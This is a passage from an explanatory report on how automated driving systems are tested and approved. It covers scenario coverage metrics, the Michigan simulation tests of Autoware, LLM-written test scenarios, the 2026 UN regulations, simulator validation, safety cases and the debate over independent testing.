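3. Derive critical scenarios from risk factors, which are conditions that make harm more likely or more severe.
4. Derive test scenarios that cover the relevant space.
5. Choose concrete values and allocate the tests.
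6. Run the tests.
7. Evaluate safety.

Its annexes sort critical scenarios by whether the risk comes from traffic, perception or vehicle control. Another annex describes constrained random testing to find critical scenarios that the list may have missed. The standard applies only to limited-access highways, which have no pedestrian crossings or ordinary junctions.

### How the combinations multiply

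Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, divide a pedestrian or cyclist crossing into a grid with five parameters:

| Parameter added | Values | Combinations so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of the ego vehicle | 7 | 7 |
| Speed of the pedestrian or cyclist | 5 | 35 |
| Angle of approach | 8 | 280 |
| Starting distance | 9 | 2,520 |
| Time of appearance | 6 | 15,120 |

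A run takes 20 to 25 seconds, so one simulator could complete the grid in about four days. A second pedestrian adds another speed, angle, distance and time, which multiplies the number of combinations by 5 × 8 × 9 × 6 = 2,160. The grid then has 32.7 million combinations and would take 23 years, and a third pedestrian would increase that to about 50,000 years.

Chandra Shekar and Arab ran 1,024 scenarios and report 100% coverage. They checked each parameter separately, so this figure means that each of the seven ego speeds occurred in at least one run, as did each of the five pedestrian speeds, and so on. Nine runs could achieve the same score, because no parameter has more than nine values. The 1,024 runs covered at most 6.8% of the possible combinations of parameter values. They also report testing 87% of the combinations they identify as critical, which is a more useful measure if they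 identified those combinations correctly.

A common compromise is to choose runs so that every pair of values of two different parameters occurs together at least once, which takes at least 9 × 8 = 72 runs here. This works well if most failures depend on only two parameters. But even the full grid samples distance only every 5 m, so it could miss a failure that occurs only at distances in between.

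### No agreed denominator for kinds of scenario

Coverage is a fraction, and for a grid the denominator is the number of cells. For kinds of scenario, the denominator would be the number of kinds that exist, which depends on how finely someone sorts them. A cut-in by a motorcycle in the rain could count as a separate kind or as one more cut-in. Coarser sorting makes 100% coverage easier to reach because there are fewer kinds to cover.

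*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) tests two coverage measures on more than 200,000 motorway scenarios in ten categories and finds that 100% coverage is possible under certain conditions. But the measures compare the catalogue with the driving data it came from, and the paper leaves the completeness of those data to future work. Programs that group similar scenarios are also limited because, as *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) points out, they can only distinguish scenarios by features that engineers chose beforehand.

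Another approach treats each recorded scenario as a random draw from traffic. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) describes a version where the tester assumes how likely an unseen kind of scenario is. If that kind makes up one in 10,000 scenarios, 30,000 recordings have a 95% chance of including it. If there are 100 such kinds, each equally rare, it takes about 76,000 recordings to have a 95% chance of finding them all. The calculation is sound, but the tester has to guess how many unseen kinds there are and how rare they are.

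Testers can avoid that guess by counting the kinds they have seen exactly once. If there are three in 100,000 recordings, the next scenario has roughly a 3 in 100,000 chance of being a new kind. This may sound negligible, but the overall crash probability per scenario is

Σ h_k·c_k + h_new·c_new

where h_k is the share of scenarios that are of kind k, c_k is the system's chance of crashing in one, and the last term covers everything outside the catalogue. Suppose the system crashes once in 100 million scenarios of the listed kinds, but in 1% of new ones. The new kinds then contribute 3 × 10⁻⁷, about 30 times as much as the whole catalogue. Tests of the listed kinds can't measure c_new.

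Accident records are a practical substitute for a complete list of driving situations, which doesn't exist. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association checks its scenarios against accident data from Germany, the United States and Japan, which guards against leaving out a common type of crash. But most of the drivers in these records are human, and a driving system may struggle in situations that people handle easily, such as the closed motorway lanes in Waymo's recalls.

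### The argument from critical situations

Li and colleagues (not the group that fitted surrogates), who called model-based verification "virtually impossible", nevertheless argue that a small catalogue could be enough. They divide driving in three ways. Traffic rules differ between a limited number of road patterns, such as merges and crossings. A car acts only on what it can see. And each car is responsible only for the space that traffic rules give it, so testers can check one car at a time with a few others around it.

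In each pattern, the ego vehicle must decide when to stop being cautious and go. Li and colleagues calculate the hardest situation in which going is still safe. The calculation requires three functions: the distance the vehicle needs to stop from a given speed, the time it takes to accelerate over a given distance, and the speed it reaches at the end of that distance.

For example, Apollo, an open-source driving system from Baidu, might approach a crossing with a yield sign at 5 m/s. It needs 6.1 m to stop, so it decides whether to go 6.1 m before the junction, which is 24 m across. By Apollo's acceleration figures, it covers these 30.1 m in about 3.8 s and leaves the junction at 11.1 m/s. In that time, a car on the main road travels about 84 m at the speed limit of 80 km/h. After leaving the junction, Apollo needs about 20 m to stop behind any car ahead. It can go safely if the arriving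 car is at least 84 m from the junction and the car ahead is at least 20 m beyond it.

If Apollo passes this test, it should also pass whenever both cars are further away. Li and colleagues call this assumption rationality, meaning that more space never turns a safe decision into an unsafe one. The cut-in formula in the first section has this property. Li and colleagues considered four patterns at four or five speeds each, which gives only 17 critical situations per driving system. Safety in each pattern must also imply safety on a journey made up of those patterns, and the system must respond identically when a test is repeated.

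Li and colleagues tested four open-source systems around the critical values and found defects in 3,962 of 14,506 cases, or 27%. They chose difficult cases, so this isn't a failure rate for ordinary driving, but the method does find failures that coarse grids would miss. For example, the LGSVL simulator's own driving system, starting from rest at a yield sign, collided with an arriving car when that car began 45.0 or 45.6 m away, but not at 44.4 or 46.3 m. They found this window, less than 2 m wide, because they used smaller steps wherever the system switched from waiting to going.

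The experiments also undermine the claim to coverage. When changing lanes at 15 m/s, Apollo waited safely at some distances but got into trouble at shorter ones. In one group of merging tests, it went ahead safely but waited when there was more room. Li and colleagues write that such anomalies make systematic defect finding "extremely difficult". They also had to change how Autoware scheduled its programs and switch off an option in Apollo to get repeatable results, so the systems they tested differed slightly from the ones people use.

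Unless the driving system is rational, passing the hardest case is little evidence that it will pass the easier ones, and the tester must again cover every distance. There is no reason to assume rationality in a network that goes straight from images to a path. Li and colleagues therefore favour conventional decision-making software, with AI used only for perception. They had not yet analysed roundabouts or four-way intersections.

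### The Michigan assessment of Autoware

Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Autoware.Universe with a catalogue of scenarios and with continuous simulated traffic. The catalogue tests 14 basic driving skills, such as responding to a cut-in. These skills correspond to every type of collision between vehicles in local crash statistics, plus crashes with pedestrians. These types made up 63.3% of the crashes in Washtenaw County, Michigan, in 2021. The catalogue represents at most that share of crashes, since one rear-end scenario doesn't cover every way a rear-end crash can happen.

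For cut-ins, they rated each case by how hard the ego vehicle would have to brake, compared with human drivers in recorded traffic. They left out trivial and unavoidable cases and tested the dangerous ones most densely. They ran every case three times, and a collision in any run meant the system failed that competency.

| Competency | Cases | Runs with a collision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Respond to a car cutting in | 36 | 0 |
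| Follow the car ahead | 40 | 0 |
| Respond to a car drifting in from the same direction | 36 | 0 |
| Respond to a pedestrian at a crosswalk | 50 | 0 |
| Pass a stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane | 84 | 0 |
| Respond to a traffic light | 40 | 0 |
| Turn left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 2.6% |
| Respond to a right-turning vehicle | 72 | 2.8% |
| Merge into a roundabout | 40 | 6.7% |
| Turn right | 37 | 32.4% |
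| Respond to a vehicle merging into a roundabout | 74 | 45.9% |
| Respond to a left-turning vehicle | 99 | 55.6% |
| Respond to an oncoming vehicle drifting into the lane | 51 | 71.2% |
| Respond to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk | 33 | 78.8% |

Autoware passed 6 of the 14 competencies. The failures are convincing, because a single counterexample is enough and several competencies produced dozens. The passes are weaker evidence, because Liu and colleagues certify a competency at 95% confidence by assuming that a pass also holds for similar cases, within a radius that shrinks as the risk grows. In their cut-in example, they set the chance of a hidden failure within that radius to zero. This is the covering argument from the section on sampling, but the radius is assumed rather than derived from a known L. If the 36 cut-in cases had been random draws, passing them all would show only that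 the system fails in less than 8% of such cut-ins.

A pass also doesn't mean the system drives well. Autoware overreacted to the other car in 81% of cut-in cases, which could cause a rear-end crash if someone is following closely.

In the second test, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated town in continuous traffic. Its crash rate, given in earlier sections, was 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, about 1,000 times the human rate. The catalogue could not have produced this number because its percentages don't account for how often each case occurs on the road.

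Continuous traffic also revealed a fault at a small roundabout. When another car came slightly into Autoware's way while entering, Autoware planned a new path to avoid it, which triggered a software error and left Autoware's car stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular position relative to each other. Liu and colleagues reported the fault to Autoware's developers, who fixed it.

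The catalogue already included vehicles merging into a roundabout, so the problem was not a missing kind of scenario. The 74 cases may never have produced the position that triggered the error. Even if one had, a test that counts only collisions would have passed a car that stopped. The rationality assumption also rules out faults like this one, because the error depended on an exact position rather than on how little room there was.

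Autoware also failed to slow down for aggressive drivers when it had right of way, which led to several crashes in roundabouts during the continuous test. A similar problem appeared in the catalogue test, in the 45.9% of runs that ended in a collision with a merging vehicle.

These results come from tests that bypassed perception, in an operational design domain restricted to a town with a 30 mph limit, in daylight and without rain. Liu and colleagues also say that this open-source system may not perform as well as commercial ones such as Waymo's. The crash rate therefore can't be used to judge how safe a commercial robotaxi is.

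Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla running the company's Full Self-Driving software on a track. It passed all ten cases, five with a left-turning vehicle and five with a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. Autoware had crashed in most of its simulated runs for these two competencies. But ten cases at 20 mph are too few to judge the Tesla, and they were intended only to show that the test works on a real car.

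### What practitioners use and what they lack

The 21 practitioners whom Song and colleagues consulted at one car company already used scenario-based testing, with coverage targets and data from real traffic. They regarded Li and colleagues' approach of finding the hardest manageable situations as highly valuable and close to their own work. They were also moving from fixed scenarios towards closed-loop tests, in which other road users react.

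Many of the company's scenarios are recordings that testers can't fully search or modify, so the company could not yet run a method that needs thousands of variations. Practitioners also doubted that some published tests, such as those that make tiny changes to the pixels of a camera image, were realistic. But they took seriously an experiment with patterned clothing, because they had seen clothing colours cause a system to miss pedestrians.

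Five of the practitioners rated 12 open questions, and two of the questions tied for first place: how to test systems that consist of a single network, and how to argue that such testing is complete. The researchers selected 16 papers on the first question but only one on the second. The method in that paper takes scenarios from real driving data and estimates how their parameters vary together. The practitioners found the paper highly relevant, but they could not determine from it what coverage to aim for, what level is achievable or how coverage relates to safety.

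### Scenarios written by language models

Language models can write the code for a scenario from a description in words. Chandra Shekar and Arab checked 200 scenarios that their model had written for the CARLA simulator. The code ran without syntax errors in 94.2% of cases and matched the description in 91.5%. The model took 2.3 hours to generate 1,000 scenarios, compared with 45 hours by hand. It also produced 23 unusual scenarios, compared with 8 by hand. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes.

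The saving in time is plausible, but there is little evidence that the testing is better. Code that runs but doesn't match its description is a particular problem, because the system may pass a test that never contained the intended danger. The results also need checking, because the paper reports a collision in one scenario but also gives a minimum distance of 30 m between the car and the obstacle and rates the risk as low. The paper doesn't give its criteria for calling a scenario unusual. The only system tested was CARLA's simple built-in one, so the results don't show whether the scenarios would expose faults in a stronger system.

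Do and colleagues describe two other tools that address parts of this. LeGEND works down from functional to logical to concrete scenarios, and ARISE repeatedly runs and repairs its code. They mainly criticize language models for relying on general knowledge of traffic, which may not match the weaknesses of the system under test. They have an interest in making this criticism because their own method, SPHINX, starts from an analysis of that system's failures. But it applies to Chandra Shekar and Arab's generator, which works from a written hazard analysis and gets no information about how the tested system has failed.

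## What do regulators accept in place of a proof?

The main international rules on driving systems, which the United Nations adopted in June 2026, require a manufacturer to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, not to prove that its cars will never crash. The manufacturer must support this argument with tests and keep checking it once the cars are on the road. Simulation counts as evidence if the manufacturer can show that the simulator is credible.

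### Two texts, one of them not yet in force

On 24 June 2026, a UNECE forum where governments agree on vehicle rules adopted two closely related texts. UN Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China, and each country decides how to put the regulation into its own law. Both apply to systems that do all the driving in at least some situations, even if a person must take over when asked, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

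Regulation 185 will take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of countries object. The official notice (United Nations, 2026) is dated 30 July 2026 and gives them six months to do so. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* forecast that the rules would enter into force in about a month, while CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) forecast late 2026 or early 2027. The global technical regulation has existed since the June vote but is not binding until a country adopts it.

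Japan's representative, who co-chairs the drafting group, said in March 2026 that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (session report in GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026).

### A careful driver as the standard

A driving system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and must perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". Neither requirement has a numerical threshold. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's summary of the draft, also quotes the rule that the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision". The rule excludes crashes that other drivers cause, but someone has to decide what caused each crash.

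The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most carmakers in the United States, objects that the rule is still absolute. Because sensors can be obscured and other people behave unpredictably, it would prefer a standard based on unreasonable risk alone. It also complains that nobody has defined how to measure a careful driver.

Draft guidance that accompanies the rules leaves the choice of benchmark largely to the manufacturer. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a company may use a model of a reference driver, a set of required behaviours or a combination. It should explain its choice, but the draft favours none of these approaches. The choice of reference driver can change the verdict on many crashes, as those provoked by Xiao and colleagues showed. A company that chose an unskilled reference driver would have fewer failures to explain, unless the authority objected.

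Even the definition of a road user is not settled. In May 2026, experts discussed a proposal to include animals, and some asked whether a driving system would then have to respond to insects.

### What the manufacturer has to provide

The rules cover the company as well as the car. From development until after deployment, a manufacturer must operate a safety management system, which is its set of procedures for finding risks, assigning responsibility and training staff. Internal and external auditors check the system periodically. An audit can show that a company investigates its crashes properly, but it gives only indirect evidence of how the car will respond when another vehicle cuts in front of it.

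To satisfy regulators without a proof, the manufacturer needs three kinds of tests. Simulation can cover many dangerous situations but may be inaccurate. Track tests use the real car in a few staged situations. Road tests include unplanned situations, though dangerous ones are rare.

The manufacturer then combines the results in a safety case, which also describes the system, its operational design domain and the design measures that keep it safe. An independent reviewer has to examine the case, but the draft did not specify whether that person must come from outside the company. Under Regulation 185, an approval authority assesses the case before the vehicle goes on sale.

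Under the global text, each country chooses whether its authority runs its own confirmatory tests. In April 2026, the engineering association SAE proposed that the guidance define the purpose of these tests as verifying that the manufacturer's testing was accurate (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). SAE made an exception for road tests, because nobody can repeat them exactly. Its proposal would also let the assessor ask for more scenarios if the manufacturer's selection seems too limited.

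After deployment, the manufacturer must monitor its fleet, report serious events quickly and send regular reports on trends. Each car carries a recorder for safety-related data. The Alliance warns that a threshold of "medical attention" for a serious event could include somebody who gets a bandage at a pharmacy, and that a modern car may need towing after minor damage to a sensor.

Reports of trivial injuries waste some time, but without mileage, nobody can calculate a crash rate from a crash count. Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit consumer organisation, therefore wants any American version of the rules to require companies to report the miles their systems drive. For its study of Waymo, the IIHS had to rely on Waymo's own mileage figure.

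### Checking the simulator

Regulators had already worked out how to assess a simulator for driver-assistance systems, in which a human remains responsible for the driving. UN Regulation 171, available on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, has an annex of principles for this. The annex treats the simulator as a toolchain, a set of connected programs and models. In outline, the manufacturer has to do the following:

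1. Describe the toolchain: its software versions, the source of its data, the people who run it, its assumptions and its known limits.
2. State what the results are for, and how much harm could follow if they were wrong. A simulator that only helps to choose track tests needs less scrutiny than one that provides the main evidence about collisions.
3. Verify the calculations. Engineers look for bugs, estimate numerical errors and find out which inputs affect the results most.
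4. Validate the toolchain against physical tests. They choose what to compare, such as the smallest gap to another car, and how closely the results must agree, then run the same scenarios both ways.
5. Estimate the remaining uncertainty and allow for it when using the results.
6. Document all this so that the authority can review it and ask for more tests.

Suppose a manufacturer sets a tolerance of 0.5 m, then finds that the smallest gap after a cut-in averages 4.0 m on the track and 4.6 m in simulation. The simulator fails because the error is 0.6 m. If engineers find that the simulated brakes are too strong, they can correct them, but they should then compare the simulator with new track runs, because they used the old ones to make the correction. If the error were within the tolerance, say 0.4 m, they could allow for it by treating every simulated gap below 0.4 m as a collision.

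The comparison covers only staged scenarios. Agreement within 0.5 m at 50 km/h on a dry track is weak evidence about a near-crash at 120 km/h in rain, and companies need simulation most for cases like that near-crash. A simulator can also match the real tests well on average and still miss rare failures. Repeating individual simulated cases on a track, as Fremont and colleagues did with a pedestrian dummy, is a better check for those failures, but it is expensive.

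The new rules apply credibility requirements to track and road tests too. The Alliance calls the requirements for simulation "extremely prescriptive" because they extend to the qualifications of individual staff, and it wants authorities to judge the simulator's output instead. It has a point, because an engineer's qualifications don't show that the brakes are modelled correctly. But an authority can check the output only where it has physical test results to compare it with. Elsewhere it has to rely on evidence of how the company built and maintains the simulator, which includes the qualifications of the people who did the work.

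Technical guidance on the details already exists. IAMTS (2021), an international alliance for mobility testing, described a four-step method for validating simulations against physical tests. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has published an appendix on assessing virtual toolchains.

### What a safety case adds to test results

Suppose a company runs 3,000 random cut-ins in simulation without a collision. By the 3/p rule, it can say with 95% confidence that the system crashes in less than 0.1% of simulated cut-ins. To claim the same for real motorways, it also has to show that:

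- the simulated gaps and closing speeds occur about as often as they do in real traffic;
- simulated drivers react to the ego vehicle much as real drivers would;
- the simulated cameras and brakes are close enough to the real ones;
- the cars on the road run the software version that it tested.

A safety case states each of these as a claim and gives the evidence for it, such as recorded cut-ins for the first and track comparisons for the third. It adds no new evidence about the car, but it makes missing evidence much harder to overlook. If the company has no evidence for the second claim, a reviewer can see that the 0.1% depends on an untested assumption. The reviewer could not tell this from a report that listed only 3,000 runs and no collisions.

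UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, is devoted to this kind of argument. Philip Koopman, who criticized the fixed braking assumptions in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, led the drafting. The standard lists topics that a safety case must address, along with common mistakes, and requires an independent assessment. It does not set a pass mark or prescribe a particular test.

It also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that can show that a claim in the safety case is false. If the safety case assumes one hard cut-in per 100,000 miles and the fleet records one per 20,000, the assumption is wrong, and the company can correct the simulation before a crash reveals the problem.

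Waymo published its twelve criteria for approving a new software release in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro and colleagues, 2025). They include cybersecurity, collision avoidance tests, predicted collision risk and compliance with traffic rules. A low predicted crash rate is therefore not enough for approval if, for instance, the car performs badly in tests of sudden conflicts.

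The collision avoidance tests compare Waymo's system in simulation with a model of a consistently attentive human driver. In reconstructions of fatal crashes that Waymo published in 2022, the system avoided 75% of the crashes when it controlled the car responding to another driver's mistake, while the model driver avoided 62.5%. The model sets a higher standard than real drivers, who are sometimes drunk or looking at a phone, but Waymo ran the simulations itself. The 2025 paper describes the approval criteria in general terms that other companies can adopt, so readers can't use it to check whether a particular release met them.

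### Four approaches to simulation evidence

The European Union has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 (latest consolidated version 24 March 2026). The regulation includes criteria for assessing a manufacturer's validation results, particularly those from virtual toolchains. EU authorities therefore examine simulation evidence before they approve a vehicle.

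The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 also uses a careful and competent human driver as its standard. Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher who worked on the UN rules, said in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026) that the UK would be among the first countries to apply them. In June 2026, the UK was preparing for its first automated passenger trials later that year.

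In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal law requires safety standards to be objective. An argument that a company has tested enough does not easily fit such a standard. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked in January for views on the draft global regulation. It explains that a country unable to adopt a global regulation tells the UN forum why in writing. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules, though the text may influence them. Federal oversight relies mainly on crash reports, investigations and recalls, so a company does not need a federal authority to accept its simulation evidence before its cars go on the road.

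China told a UN session in January 2026 that its national regulation builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

### Who should run the tests?

The manufacturer chooses the scenarios, the simulator and the reference driver, and usually nobody outside the company can rerun the tests. Consumer Reports warns that without meaningful independent evaluation, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". It suggests that NHTSA evaluate the systems itself or require independent experts to verify and validate them. In its December 2024 survey, 79% of American adults at least somewhat supported requiring automated vehicles to pass a "vision test" to check that they can detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human driver.

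The Alliance doubts that outside review would work well. It says no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the global text expects, and that third-party testers may lack the capacity to cover complex traffic. It also worries about trade secrets and delays. Its members have an interest in this conclusion because they would bear the costs of outside review, but the shortage of expertise is plausible because an assessor has to understand neural networks, traffic statistics and the particular simulator.

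The Alliance and Consumer Reports both want objective criteria for what counts as driving like a careful human. The Alliance adds that the text doesn't specify how many scenarios are enough, which it says leaves manufacturers with an "infinite test space". The two groups disagree mostly about who should check the evidence and whether to check it before deployment.

Defenders of safety cases argue that manufacturers can tune a system to a fixed test. In 2015, American regulators found that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A fixed list of tests also becomes outdated. If the list omits motorway lane closures, a system that drives into closed lanes can still pass, whereas a company can add a new hazard to its safety case as soon as it learns of one.

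These are good arguments against a published list of identical tests, but they don't rule out third-party testing. A tester could keep the scenarios secret and draw new ones for every software release. If 3,000 random cut-ins produced no collision, the tester would have the same 0.1% bound as the company in the example above, without seeing any code. The University of Michigan's assessment of Autoware shows that outsiders can run such tests on an open-source system.

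A company with a commercial system would have to connect its software to the tester's simulator, which would need to reproduce the company's cameras and lidar. If it couldn't, the test would have to skip perception, as the Michigan tests did. The company could also learn the simulator's quirks over time. If the car failed, the company might blame the simulator, so the tester would need the same kind of evidence that its simulator is credible as the UN rules require from manufacturers.

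Independent tests could also serve as evidence within a safety case. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN rules allow this through confirmatory testing, and the drafters plan at least two more rounds of amendments, with final proposals due by January 2029.
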